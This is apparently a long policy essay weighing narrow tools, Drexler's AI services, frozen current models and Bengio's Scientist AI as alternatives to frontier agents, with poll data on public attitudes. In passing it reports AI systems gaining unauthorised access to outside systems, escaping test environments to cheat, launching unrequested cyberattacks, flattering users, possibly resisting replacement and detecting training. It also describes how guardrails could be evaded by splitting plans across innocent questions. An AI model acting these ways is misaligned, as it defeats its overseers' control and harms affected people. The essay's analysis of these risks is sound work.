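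The services would also include AI research. Some systems would design new ones, so the collection could grow to cover nearly every task, including tasks nobody had thought of at the start. People would choose what to build and check the results. Customers could then get the same work from the services as from an agent that can do everything, so such an agent would offer "no compelling value", in the words of one of his chapter titles.

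Drexler's plan would supply much more of what people want than Aguirre's, and could even deliver general automation, one task at a time. Some opponents of frontier AI would reject it for that reason. Drexler expects the services together to reach superhuman ability and to speed up AI research as they do, and he acknowledges that they could help someone build a dangerous agent and could make malicious people more powerful. A campaigner who wants to stop superintelligence cannot easily recommend a substitute that is also expected to produce it.

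Part of his forecast has held up, since companies do sell AI as products for writing software, answering customers and searching documents. But many of these products use the same few general-purpose models, whereas he expected broad abilities to come from combining more specialised components. The demand for coding agents does not quite refute his claim about value, because a programmer who asks an agent to fix a bug is buying a limited service, even if the model behind it could do many other jobs.

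### Keeping today's models

The simplest substitute for stronger AI is the AI people already have. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that wants to prevent superintelligence, published a draft international agreement in 2025. Under it, a coalition led by the United States and China would halt work on more dangerous systems but let people keep using current, safe applications.

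Present users would give up very little under a halt of this kind. Someone who relies on a chatbot for recipes would still have it the next day. Britain similarly made its cigarette ban easier to accept by exempting adults who already smoked.

However, the draft would limit new training runs to 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10²⁵ to train GPT-4, which it released in 2023. If so, developers could use only a twentieth of that for a new model, and they might struggle to replace the best current models even with more efficient methods. Existing models would also gradually become outdated, because they would lack information about recent laws or software unless someone supplied it.

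The timing of a halt matters more than its wording. Aguirre wrote in March 2025 that AI's autonomy lagged behind its other abilities, and thought tools comparable to the best systems of the time were probably manageable. By late 2026, Anthropic had disclosed in its prospectus that its models had gained unauthorised access to real outside systems during security tests. Nolan also reports that the company estimated 5–7% of its revenue that year came from customers it later found to be breaking its rules. Each year of delay makes the models a halt would freeze more useful, and so better substitutes, but also brings them closer to what the halt is supposed to prevent.

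If each plan worked as its supporters describe, it would meet the five needs to very different degrees.

| | Aguirre's tools | Drexler's services | Today's models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat assistance | Mostly | Yes | Yes |
| Coding and office agents | With close supervision or strict limits | Yes, as separate tasks | Yes, without further improvement |
| Scientific discovery | Much of it, more slowly | Yes | Some of it |
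| Military advantage | Only if rivals accept similar limits | Uncertain | Only if rivals stop too |
| General automation | No | Yes, gradually | No |

### What have specialised systems achieved?

Some of the best evidence for narrow AI comes from biology. AlphaFold, made by Google DeepMind, predicts the shape of a protein from the sequence of its building blocks. Finding one shape by experiment can take months or years, whereas the company has published predictions for more than 200 million proteins. Two of AlphaFold's developers shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. A general-purpose chatbot would be a poor replacement for it.

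Weather forecasting is similar. In 2025 the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts began running an AI model alongside its conventional one, which simulates the physics of the atmosphere. The AI model is more accurate on many measures and uses about a thousandth of the energy per forecast.

Waymo's driverless cars, which give more than half a million rides a week, show that narrow AI can also act in the physical world. Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026) reports that Waymo's own analysis of over 270 million driverless miles found 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers have. In Aguirre's terms, a driverless car has autonomy and a high level of skill but little generality, because it can only drive. California barred the cars from its freeways in November 2026 after several entered a construction closure, so they still have limits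 even at driving.

In all three successes, developers had extensive data to draw on and could tell fairly easily whether the system was right. Biologists had spent decades recording protein structures, meteorologists had decades of weather data, and Waymo had its own driving records. Developers have neither advantage for much of what people ask a chatbot or an office agent to do. No database records the correct way to reorganise a charity or reply to an angry customer, and people disagree about what a good answer would be.

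### Who proved the Riemann hypothesis?

A general-purpose model has overtaken specialised systems in competition mathematics. Mathematics should suit specialised AI well, because a computer can check whether a proof is correct. In 2024 two specialised systems from Google DeepMind, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, reached silver-medal standard on the problems of the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. A year later a version of Gemini, the company's general-purpose model, reached gold. It read the problems in ordinary English, whereas people had translated them into a formal language for the specialised systems.

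The most famous result of 2026 also came from a general-purpose model. In November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how prime numbers are distributed. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026), an article in the newsletter Understanding AI, reports that he found the proof with Claude, the model that Anthropic sells for chat and office work. The proof is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

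OpenAI had released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture the month before. The proof implies that for many optimisation problems, computers cannot efficiently do even slightly better than the standard approximate methods. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) quotes a specialist who had worked on the conjecture for years and thought the proof contained a completely new construction. This is slightly weaker evidence for general AI than Claude's proof, because OpenAI could have built a specialised system for mathematics even though it sells general models.

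Aguirre could fairly cite the work on the Riemann hypothesis as partial support for his position. An expert guided the work and Lean, which is ordinary software, checked the answer, which is close to the arrangement he recommends. But Alpöge said that Claude far outpaced him near the end. The argument that the world already has nuclear physicists also does not work well here, because the world already had mathematicians, who had been trying to prove the hypothesis for more than 160 years.

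This does not prove that a narrow system could not have done the same. Developers might now be able to train a model on mathematics alone, or use a general model to produce the training material for such a model. But defenders of narrow tools, who in 2024 could point to a specialised system as the world's best AI at mathematics, had to argue by 2026 that these tools could catch up.

General models' lead in mathematics may also matter less to the public than it seems. Very few people would notice if the Riemann hypothesis had stayed unproved. They would care a great deal if general models were equally superior at finding cures, but mathematics is only suggestive evidence about that, because nobody can check a new drug by computer alone. Drugs still have to be tested in laboratories and on patients, which slows down general and narrow systems alike.

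### Why do employers pay for generality?

A general model saves employers the expense of building a separate tool for each task. Suppose a narrow tool costs £50,000 to develop and saves each company that uses it £200 over the tool's life. It is worth developing if

number of companies × £200 > £50,000,

that is, if more than 250 companies need it. Plenty of companies need to transcribe meetings or translate documents, so specialised tools for these jobs exist. But an office also has hundreds of small, odd tasks, such as reconciling two suppliers' incompatible spreadsheets. If only 20 companies have a particular problem, together they would save £4,000, and nobody will spend £50,000 to solve it. A general model can attempt it at once.

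A company may have so many rare tasks that together they are worth more than the common ones, even if each is worth little. So the claim that narrow tools can do "almost everything" may be true of the most common tasks and still badly understate what employers would lose without frontier AI.

Drexler's answer would be to make development cheaper. If AI could build the same tool for £2,000, the tool would pay for itself with just over ten companies, so the 20 companies in the example would get one. But a system that can build a new tool for any purpose is itself a very general programmer. Companies would then use narrow tools instead of general AI in their daily work, but would still depend on general AI to build those tools.

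Programming is a doubtful example of a narrow task, because software runs banks, factories and power grids, and AI research consists largely of writing it. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus as saying that the core of its business plan is to have AI improve AI, and that the company will lose to its rivals if this fails. Exempting coding from a ban on general agents would therefore allow the use that may matter most for building superintelligence, while banning it too would remove a product for which employers already pay a great deal.

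Aguirre's rules allow some options between these two. An agent could write code within limits that its developer can guarantee, while a person approves each important change. Employers would get much of the benefit but would have to pay supervisors, whose share of the cost would grow as agents work faster. General systems that only give advice would be another compromise, if developers can keep them from acting as agents.

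It also matters who makes the tools. In a LessWrong discussion, *Does your altruism take into account benefits from economic growth?*, one participant raises the idea that people could "just" build AI that writes fiction and avoid the catastrophically risky kind. Another replies that nobody controls the whole industry, so money spent on harmless uses still helps it expand. This objection is much stronger for a story written by Claude than for a weather forecast from a public agency. Anti-smoking campaigners face a similar problem with cigarette companies that sell vapes.

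### When a rival keeps the stronger product

The value of military AI depends on what an opponent has, whereas an electric car is no less useful to its owner if the neighbours still drive petrol cars. Armed forces could use narrow systems to recognise targets, plan supplies and defend networks. If both sides used only narrow systems, neither would lose its relative position, but a side that did so alone might be at a disadvantage even if its tools did those tasks well.

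Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has argued for a strategy in which a coalition of democracies develops powerful AI quickly, denies its adversaries the necessary chips, and gains military superiority. Someone who wants superiority will not accept a substitute that offers equality. *The Hopium Wars* replies that nobody can yet control AGI, so whichever country builds it first will lose control to the machines, and a country that gives up AGI loses nothing of value. If so, each country should limit itself to tools even if its rivals do not, though it would still want to stop its rivals from building AGI.

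The disagreement is therefore mainly about whether a government could control AGI. An AGI it couldn't control would give it no military advantage, so no substitute would be needed. If it could control AGI, narrow tools would be an adequate military substitute only under an agreement that countries can verify. Tegmark offers good reasons to doubt that companies know how to control AGI, but a government that thinks its rival has even a modest chance of doing so may not want to risk relying on narrow tools.

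*Engineering the future* suggests giving security agencies another project, modelled on the Apollo programme, to fund secure chips, provably safe software and scientific research with AI. This would probably make a country less vulnerable to hackers, but it would be less useful to a general who wants to outthink an enemy's AI.

### The need that no tool is meant to meet

Investors are paying for much more than today's chatbots and coding agents. A valuation of $1.5–2 trillion would be 22 to 30 times Anthropic's annualised third-quarter revenue. Mowshowitz puts the company's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion. Such sums make sense only if Anthropic expects to sell far more than it does now.

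Aguirre says companies hope to capture a significant fraction of the world's $100 trillion annual output by replacing human workers. Even 1% would be $1 trillion a year, about 15 times what Anthropic was earning in the third quarter. Aguirre would forbid the combination of autonomy, generality and intelligence that would let AI replace people wholesale. Tool AI cannot replace workers on that scale without defeating the purpose of the ban.

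He still expects Tool AI to support an enormous industry and to displace many workers over years, so investors would not lose everything. But they would lose a great deal, like oil exporters, whose income electric cars do not replace. Better tools could satisfy most people who use AI without compensating the shareholders of a company valued on the expectation that it will automate much of the economy.

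How much this weighs against a stigma depends on who has to be persuaded. Many people who enjoy using a chatbot don't want AI to do their jobs, so they would lose little by giving up general automation and might even be relieved. Employers would be harder to persuade, because some of the savings they want from agents are the wages of people they would no longer need.

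## Can a capable AI be kept from acting as an agent?

A programmer can turn an AI that answers questions into one that acts by adding a short piece of code, whereas a solar panel can't be turned into a coal-fired power station. This makes it harder to offer non-agentic AI as the respectable alternative to frontier AI. If customers can easily convert the substitute into the condemned product, campaigners can hardly use it to show that people don't need that product.

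There are good arguments that developers could build a capable, general AI with no goals of its own, although nobody has yet built one that rivals today's best models. Stopping other people from turning it into an agent is harder, and depends more on who controls access to it than on how it works.

### Predicting and acting

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) divide agency into three properties, each a matter of degree: intelligence, the range of actions open to a system, and goal-directedness, which means favouring some outcomes over others. A chess program is goal-directed because it chooses moves to bring about a particular result, whereas a weather model only forecasts. Bengio and colleagues argue that an AI needs all three properties to escape human control, so removing any one would prevent most loss-of-control disasters. Aguirre's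 proposed ban relies on a similar combination of properties.

Whether a language model acts as an agent can depend on how it is trained and prompted. Bengio and colleagues do not count a model as goal-directed if it has only learned to continue human text. But if a user describes a goal to such a model, it will produce what a person with that goal would probably write.

Companies then train their models further with reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat behaviour that scored well. According to Bengio's *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (2026), they use it to improve the model's reasoning, teach it to complete tasks with software tools, and make its answers more pleasing to human raters. Bengio thinks this makes models behave as if they were pursuing whatever the training rewarded. Models flatter users because flattery scores well, and may resist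 replacement because staying in operation helps with almost any task.

### How would a Scientist AI work?

Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, wants to build what he calls a Scientist AI, which would understand agents without being one itself. He writes in *Introducing LawZero* that "the psychologist can study a sociopath without acting like one."

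The 2025 paper gives the system two components. A world model generates theories that could explain the available data, each made up of statements about causes and effects. It then weights the theories by Bayes' rule:

weight of a theory ∝ plausibility before seeing the data × probability of the data if the theory is true.

Shorter theories start out more plausible. Each extra bit of length halves a theory's initial plausibility, so ten extra bits reduce it by a factor of 1,024.

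An inference machine then takes a question and a possible answer, and estimates the probability that the answer is true:

probability of the answer = sum over all theories of (weight × probability of the answer if the theory is true).

Nobody could work through every theory, so a neural network approximates the sum. With more computing power, the approximation should come closer to the one correct value. Bengio and colleagues therefore expect a Scientist AI to become safer as it grows, but they cite evidence that current models become more deceptive as they grow. *AI and World Models* (2026) points out that they do not explicitly define how much of the world the theories would cover, so the theories may include people's minds and social lives.

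A Scientist AI would also learn from text differently than a chatbot does. If thousands of web pages claim that the Earth is flat, a chatbot learns that people write such things. A Scientist AI would record that someone made the claim and look for the best explanation, which is probably that the writer was mistaken. Only things like measurements and mathematical proofs would enter the data as facts. Users could then ask what is true, not just what people tend to say.

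Bengio and colleagues propose three uses for a Scientist AI: helping researchers make discoveries, helping them find out whether anyone can build superintelligence safely, and acting as a guardrail for AI agents. As a guardrail, it would estimate the probability that an agent's next action will cause harm, and block the action if the risk is too high. But it would have to be at least as capable as the agent, so a small Scientist AI could not reliably guard the most powerful systems. A guardrail also supplements agents rather than replacing them. Of the three uses, scientific research comes closest to replacing something people want from frontier AI.

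### One drug, two systems

Suppose researchers ask a Scientist AI whether a new drug slows a disease. The drug blocks an enzyme that is unusually active in patients. The system evaluates three theories (the numbers are invented).

| Theory | Weight | Chance that the drug works, if the theory is true | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| The enzyme causes the disease, and the drug blocks it | 50% | 80% | 40% |
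| The enzyme is only a by-product of the disease | 30% | 10% | 3% |
| The enzyme causes the disease, but little of the drug reaches it | 20% | 5% | 1% |
| All theories | 100% | – | 44% |

It answers 44% and lists the theories behind that figure. The researchers can also ask which experiment would teach them most. If an experiment has two possible results, with probabilities *p* and 1 − *p*, and each theory firmly predicts one of them, the expected gain in information is

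−*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*) bits.

Measuring how much of the drug reaches the enzyme would test the theory that too little gets there, which has a weight of 20%, and would yield 0.72 bits of information. Breeding mice without the enzyme would test the theory that the enzyme is only a by-product, which has a weight of 30%, and would yield 0.88 bits. The system therefore recommends the mouse experiment, and people decide whether to run it. If the mice stay healthy, the drug's chance of working rises to 59%, and if they fall ill, it drops to 10%.

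An agent told to develop the drug might start with the same estimate of 44%, but would then order chemicals, hire a laboratory and design a clinical trial. Suppose a fair trial has a 44% chance of success, and a trial that has no control group and recruits patients likely to improve anyway has a 70% chance. An agent trained to produce successful trials will choose the misleading one unless something stops it. A Scientist AI asked about the misleading trial would report a 70% chance that the trial succeeds and a 44% chance that the drug works.

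An agent still has the advantage of doing the work itself. *An AI Scientist benchmark* (2026), from the British research funding agency ARIA, describes a research agent called Albert. One part of Albert uses laboratory tools to make initial observations, another proposes hypotheses and experiments, and a third chooses what to test next. The cycle repeats until Albert judges it has found all the laws it was looking for. Researchers with a Scientist AI could follow the same cycle, but they would have to carry out or approve each step.

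### How well would the safeguards work?

The 2025 paper describes several ways to keep goals from creeping into a Scientist AI. Each leaves a gap.

| Safeguard | How it works | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| No rewards from the world | Training uses fixed data and ignores what the system's answers cause | Goals could still arise by accident |
| One correct answer | The data and initial assumptions determine each probability, so the system has nothing to choose | Questions with contradictory assumptions have no correct answer |
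| No memory | The system treats each question as its first | Users can include earlier answers in a new question |
| Hypothetical questions | The system predicts what would happen if nobody saw its answer | In reality, people do see it |
| Preference for short theories | A theory with a hidden agenda is usually longer, so it gets less weight | Some agendas may need little extra length |

Predictions that affect their own outcome pose a particular problem. If a trusted AI predicts a 90% chance that a bank will fail, depositors may withdraw their money and cause the failure. If it predicts a 5% chance, they may stay calm and the bank may survive. Either forecast could be accurate, so requiring accuracy does not settle which one the AI should give, and the choice affects whether the bank survives.

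*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) assigns such choices to ordinary software that surrounds the predictor and follows written rules people can inspect. This makes the choices visible, but the combined system still influences events.

The same paper tries to show mathematically that training is very unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor by accident. Serious harm, it argues, would require many coordinated errors, such as underestimating the risk of every step in a long plan. Very few possible predictors would make exactly those errors, and training would have no particular reason to favour them, because it never rewards a predictor for the effects of its answers. The result is

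probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ *C* × *R*.

Here *R* is the largest share of dangerous predictors, before training begins, in any group with similar training scores, and *C* is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If *R* were one in a billion and *C* were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million.

How reassuring the inequality is depends on *C* and *R*. Bengio and colleagues give reasons to expect both to be small but do not measure them for a real system. Their condition on training also permits some kinds of steering. In one of their examples, a predictor's forecasts push a number up or down. The condition requires the predictor to treat positive and negative numbers symmetrically, which rules out forecasts that always push the number towards 5 but allows forecasts that always push it towards 0.

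The argument also assumes that developers do not build a goal into the system's initial assumptions. *Active Inference* (2026) describes how an assumption can act as a goal. In its theory, an agent's preferences are prior probabilities, so the agent treats the outcomes it favours as likely and acts to make them happen. A biased expectation could work similarly in a predictor whose answers influence events.

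Finally, the proof covers only hidden goals in the predictor itself, not mistakes, deliberate misuse or agents that people build on top of it.

### What has LawZero built?

Bengio founded LawZero, a non-profit in Montreal, in June 2025 to develop the Scientist AI. It had about 40 staff in July 2026 (Patriquin, 2026, *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI*). The podcaster Rob Wiblin reports that it had raised about $35 million from donors by spring 2026, but a model on the scale of the best commercial ones would cost billions. The chipmaker NVIDIA has since donated computing resources.

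LawZero's main achievement so far is the mathematical safety case. The design depends on sorting training data into facts and mere claims, but the paper lists requirements for this step without offering a finished method. LawZero plans to train small models from scratch and compare them with ordinary models of the same size trained on the same data. It also plans to retrain existing models, which is quicker but loses the mathematical guarantees. It aims to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* (2026).

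LawZero has published experimental results on other developers' models. In a study listed on its *Research* page, researchers disturbed the internal activity of Llama, Olmo and Qwen models while the models processed one sentence of a text, then asked them which sentence it was. The models could easily tell, often with perfect accuracy. With examples, they could also learn to distinguish two kinds of disturbance, one of which developers sometimes use in training. A model might therefore be able to detect that it is in training and behave differently afterwards. This is a reason to want an alternative to current models, but it is not evidence that a Scientist AI would work.

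LawZero has not decided what it will eventually sell. One of its executives told Patriquin that it first aims to build a guardrail for existing models, and that "maybe at the end" there will be a new model to compete with ChatGPT and Claude. The Scientist AI is a less developed substitute than DuPont's new refrigerant was when governments signed the Montreal Protocol.

### Google Maps and the cure for cancer

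The debate over whether AI can remain a tool began long before ChatGPT. In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticised the Singularity Institute, now called MIRI, for neglecting "tool AI". His example was Google Maps, which finds a good route and shows it to the user, who does the driving. He suggested that an advanced AI could likewise calculate which action would best achieve some aim and explain its reasoning, without taking the action itself.

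Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the institute, answered in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* that route planning is a misleadingly easy case, because everyone knows what makes a route good and drivers can check it for themselves. A plan to cure cancer could have far more versions and consequences than anyone could read, so the AI would have to select a few plans and decide which side effects to mention. To do this well, it would need to predict how people would react to what it showed them, which would make informing them hard to separate from steering them.

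This is a serious problem for a tool that designs grand plans, but a much smaller one for a tool that diagnoses an illness from test results. Many useful tools can work without predicting their user's reaction. A Scientist AI would avoid part of the problem by estimating probabilities for plans that people suggest. But people would still need something to narrow down the options for very large problems.

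*Tools want to become agents* makes a simpler argument. Suppose a company asks a tool for the best plan to achieve a goal with the resources it has. One of those resources is the tool itself, which may be cleverer and faster than any of the employees, so the best plan could well be to let it run the project. The tool needs no ambition to recommend this, because it may simply be good advice. The company can refuse, but that may be difficult if its competitors accept such advice.

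### Do agents also learn better?

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the essayist Gwern Branwen argues that agents will outcompete tools, partly because being able to act makes them more useful. If a job takes 1,000 steps and a person needs 30 seconds to approve each one, the approvals alone take more than eight hours. A company that skips the approvals will finish sooner and pay less.

Branwen also claims, more surprisingly, that agents will become more intelligent, because they can choose what data to learn from and how to use their computing power. Suppose a researcher wants to find the lowest effective dose of a drug out of 1,024 possible doses, and each test shows whether one dose works. By testing the middle of the remaining doses each time, the researcher halves the possibilities with each test and finds the answer in ten. Testing ten doses chosen at random would leave about 170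 possibilities on average.

Bengio and colleagues have a good reply to this. A Scientist AI would recommend the same ten tests because they offer the most information. It needs to calculate what a test would reveal, but it does not need to prefer one result to another. They would train a separate neural network to suggest informative experiments, using results simulated by the world model. The 2026 design can also use extra computation on a difficult question. An AI can therefore choose data and computation well without having goals in the outside world, although testing is slower if a person has to carry out every test.

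Experience with language models gives both sides some support. The models acquired most of their knowledge by imitating text they had not chosen, and they became surprisingly general while still mostly answering questions, which counts against the idea that intelligence requires agency. But developers then turned to reinforcement learning to improve the models' reasoning and their ability to complete tasks, which is roughly what one would expect if Branwen is right. No one has yet compared a large Scientist AI with a model trained this way.

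The stronger argument for agents is that they are useful. Drexler answers that people can buy the same work as a collection of limited services. He does not deny that others will build agents, and *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents* quotes him saying that the importance of concerns about such agents is "assumed, not debated". His argument therefore shows at most that people could do without general agents, not that they will.

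Bengio has partly conceded the point. In April 2026 he told Wiblin that the world is demanding agents and that he plans to build an agentic Scientist AI after the guardrail. It would use the predictor to estimate how likely each possible action is to achieve both the user's goal and a safety goal, and choose what to do based on those estimates. He believes similar guarantees would apply, but LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes such agents as current research. If the plan succeeds, it will produce a safer agent rather than a non-agentic substitute.

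### From chat to agents

Companies have moved quickly in the direction Branwen predicted. In October 2024 Anthropic released a version of Claude that could operate a computer. By February 2025, Bengio and colleagues were writing that the leading AI companies were increasingly focused on general-purpose agents, and by mid-2026 agents were a main source of growth at both OpenAI and Anthropic.

*Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which Yudkowsky co-wrote, argues that companies are deliberately building agents because their customers want them. It adds that training a model to be more effective also tends to make it act more like an agent. The supplement's example is OpenAI's o1, which got out of its test environment to fix a broken test.

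AI is becoming more agentic even in scientific research, where non-agentic AI looks most promising. ARIA's *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (2026) describes systems that form hypotheses, then design and run experiments in automated laboratories, though it reports only the "early shoots" of this. Some companies limit what the AI controls. Potato, which makes laboratory software, uses a language model to propose ideas but predictable software to measure liquids. Its technology chief told R&D World that being "95% correct" about volumes can invalidate a whole experiment.

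This is strong evidence that customers find agents useful, but weaker evidence that tools inevitably become agents. Companies chose to train their models to act, and Potato shows that they can also choose where to stop. Agents can also cause damage. In the incidents Bengio discussed in September 2026, agents escaped containment to cheat on their tasks and launched cyberattacks nobody had requested. A company that had to pay for such damage might find slower, supervised tools more attractive.

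### Could the law stop people from converting a tool?

Anyone with access to a capable question-answering model can try to turn it into an agent. A simple program prompts the model for the next step toward a goal, carries out the answer, adds the result to the next prompt, and repeats. Bengio and colleagues warn that a user could do this to a Scientist AI, even inadvertently. The model's lack of memory would not prevent it, because the program can store the earlier results.

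In March 2023, about two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4, a developer published Auto-GPT, a free program of this kind. It attracted a lot of interest but often got stuck. Small errors add up over a long task. If a model gets each step right 95% of the time and cannot recover from mistakes, it will complete a 50-step task only 8% of the time. At 99% accuracy it will succeed 61% of the time, and at 99.9%, 95% of the time. A more accurate predictor therefore makes a better agent, and LawZero is trying to make its predictor more accurate.

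A law could hardly stop people from writing such a program, because it is short and resembles many harmless ones, such as software that orders more stock when a forecast predicts a shortage. Regulating access to the model is more realistic. If the developer runs the model on its own computers, a licence could require the developer to identify customers, check every question and answer with a guardrail, and cut off anyone who runs an unapproved agent. Some customers would try to evade these checks by spreading a plan over many innocent-looking questions. The model keeps no record of earlier questions, so the developer would have to keep separate records to spot the pattern.

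Licensing would work much less well if the developer let people download the model, because they could then run it privately and remove any guardrail. A non-agentic AI that anyone can download may therefore be a poor substitute from a campaigner's point of view, however safe it is when released. Bengio and colleagues say that technical measures are not enough and also call for legislation and international treaties.

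*LLMs as a planning overhang* considers restricting agents while promoting language models as tools, but predicts that people will build agents anyway. It also warns that good planning tools would make those agents more powerful once built. The prediction is probably right about hobbyists and determined governments, but it is less convincing about large companies, which need customers, investors and insurance, and would find it hard to sell an illegal product openly.

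How much evasion matters depends on what the law is for. A stigma on AI agents could survive the existence of some illegal agents, as the stigma on smoking has survived the illegal trade in cigarettes. But if a single superintelligent agent could cause a catastrophe, a law meant to prevent that would have to stop every conversion of a sufficiently powerful model into an agent.

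## Would a safer kind of AI help the case against frontier AI or blunt it?

A safer kind of AI could help campaigners by letting people condemn the race to superintelligence without giving up medical research or driverless cars. It could also weaken their case if frontier companies present their products as the safe choice or if voters decide that rules are enough. In one American poll, most voters preferred a ban on more powerful AI to no regulation, but only about a fifth preferred the ban to compulsory safety standards.

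A safer kind of AI would also find it harder to compete than renewable energy did. Solar power overtook fossil fuels, whose cost barely changed, whereas frontier AI gets better and cheaper every year.

### What have campaigners condemned?

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published the *Statement on Superintelligence*. Its signatories want a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that companies can do it safely and the public strongly supports it. According to its preamble, AI tools "may bring unprecedented health and prosperity". The institute counted almost 65,000 signatures, from people as far apart politically as Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former chief strategist, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, which another broad coalition published in March 2026, also recommends controllable AI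 tools.

Geoffrey Miller, a psychologist at the University of New Mexico, wants campaigners to go much further and condemn the people who build, fund and defend artificial general intelligence. He argues that people judge other people more readily than they judge abstract risks, and that nobody will believe campaigners who call AI a threat to everyone's children but stay on friendly terms with its developers. He says developers could redeem themselves by quitting and speaking out. He does not object to people working on narrow AI, such as driverless cars. A researcher at OpenAI replied that such attacks did not make him want to talk to the people making them.

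Yoshua Bengio took a gentler approach in an open letter to AI researchers in October 2026. He urged those who put safety first to leave the frontier companies, but added that he was not judging those who stay. He offered his non-profit, LawZero, as an alternative.

In November 2026, as Anthropic prepared to sell shares to the public, a group of scientists, lawyers and campaigners signed *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which accuses the company of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it, and concludes that it "is not a safe AI company". The signatories include Miller, Anthony Aguirre, Max Tegmark and two co-founders of the climate group 350.org, Bill McKibben and Phil Aroneanu. They also include Thomas Wolf of Hugging Face, which distributes downloadable AI models, and the accelerationist known as Beff Jezos (Constantin, 2026, *‘Not a safe AI company’*). Accelerationists want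 AI to develop as fast as possible. A group this mixed would struggle to agree on what kind of AI to recommend, even though it could agree to criticise Anthropic.

| Appeal | What it condemns | What kind of AI it accepts |
|---|---|---|
| *Statement on Superintelligence* | Developing superintelligence before it is safe and popular | AI tools |
| *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* | A race to replace people | Trustworthy, controllable tools |
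| Miller's argument | The people building general AI and superintelligence | Narrow AI, such as driverless cars |
| Bengio's letter | The race between frontier companies, but not everyone who works for them | AI that is safe by design |
| *The MisAnthropic Statement* | Anthropic's claim to be safe | None named |

Four of the five appeals name a kind of AI that should be kept. This fits the idea that campaigners need, or think they need, an acceptable alternative. But the appeals mostly describe what such an AI should be like, and none offers a product that could replace an office agent today.

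### Does frontier AI carry a stigma yet?

Frontier AI does not yet carry a stigma comparable to tobacco's. The November statement targets one company, so it resembles a boycott of a single brand. But Joe Benton, who left Anthropic's safety team in late August 2026, had already argued in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (September 2026) that the danger is not confined to one company, because competition pushes all of them to neglect safety.

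However, there are signs that a norm is forming. *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes a surge of public attention to AI risk after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 because he feared that AI could cause human extinction. Leaders of frontier companies have also called for a slowdown. According to Bengio, they justify continuing by arguing that China must not build the technology first, or that only their own company would use it morally. These excuses resemble the American excuses for using landmines, which Finnemore and Sikkink took as evidence of a norm.

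The warning about "political backlash" in Anthropic's prospectus is poor evidence of a stigma. *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company fears retaliation for its views on safety, not for building AI.

Few people seem to reject AI altogether on moral grounds. *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) found that 49.5% of Americans disagreed that creating AI is wrong whatever the benefits. Even if everyone else agreed, which is unlikely, they would be only about half the public, well short of the supermajority that a stigma requires. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) similarly found that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it.

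### What do people think of tools and superintelligence?

Polls find strong support for caution, but the results depend heavily on what pollsters describe and which alternatives they offer. The table draws on Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), the Future of Life Institute's *New Poll* (2026), the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) and an Associated Press-NORC poll reported in Ortutay and Sanders's *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026). The 69% figure for the Future of Life Institute's poll comes from the website AI Productivity.

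| Poll | Who took part | Subject | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bryson Gillette, autumn 2025 | 2,000 US adults | Autonomous AI as good as human experts | 57% would never develop it, or only once it is controllable and safe; 17% would develop it as usual or faster |
| Bryson Gillette, autumn 2025 | The same people | AI far better than the best humans at almost all cognitive tasks | 64% and 16% |
| Future of Life Institute, February 2026 | 1,004 likely US voters | Superintelligence | 69% would ban it until it is proven safe |
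| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | 1,007 likely US voters | A ban on more powerful AI, or no regulation | 63% chose the ban, 17% no regulation |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | The same sample | A ban on more powerful AI, or compulsory standards | 21% chose the ban, 66% standards |
| AP-NORC, October 2026 | US adults | The pace of AI development | 64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% too slow |

Bryson Gillette told respondents that expert-level AI can "independently pursue complex goals" and run a business plan or a research project, for example, without human guidance. It told them that superhuman AI would also outmanoeuvre human organisations and design better versions of itself. Respondents were only slightly more opposed to superhuman AI than to expert-level AI. Among the quarter who knew most about what AI can already do, 71% opposed expert-level AI and 72% opposed superhuman AI.

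This suggests that an AI's independence may worry people about as much as superhuman intelligence does, which is encouraging for anyone offering a non-agentic substitute. But Bryson Gillette didn't describe a controllable tool for comparison, so the survey can't show that people would accept one. Shown a list of possible benefits, 83% of respondents also thought curing diseases was a good reason to develop expert-level AI. A tool that cured diseases more slowly might disappoint many of the people who say they want caution.

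### Do people still want a ban when they have another option?

The AI Policy Institute's poll is the closest thing to a test of whether an acceptable alternative weakens opposition to frontier AI. It measured support for banning AI systems more powerful than today's until research proves them safe. Support fell from 63% to 21% when the alternative was compulsory standards instead of no regulation.

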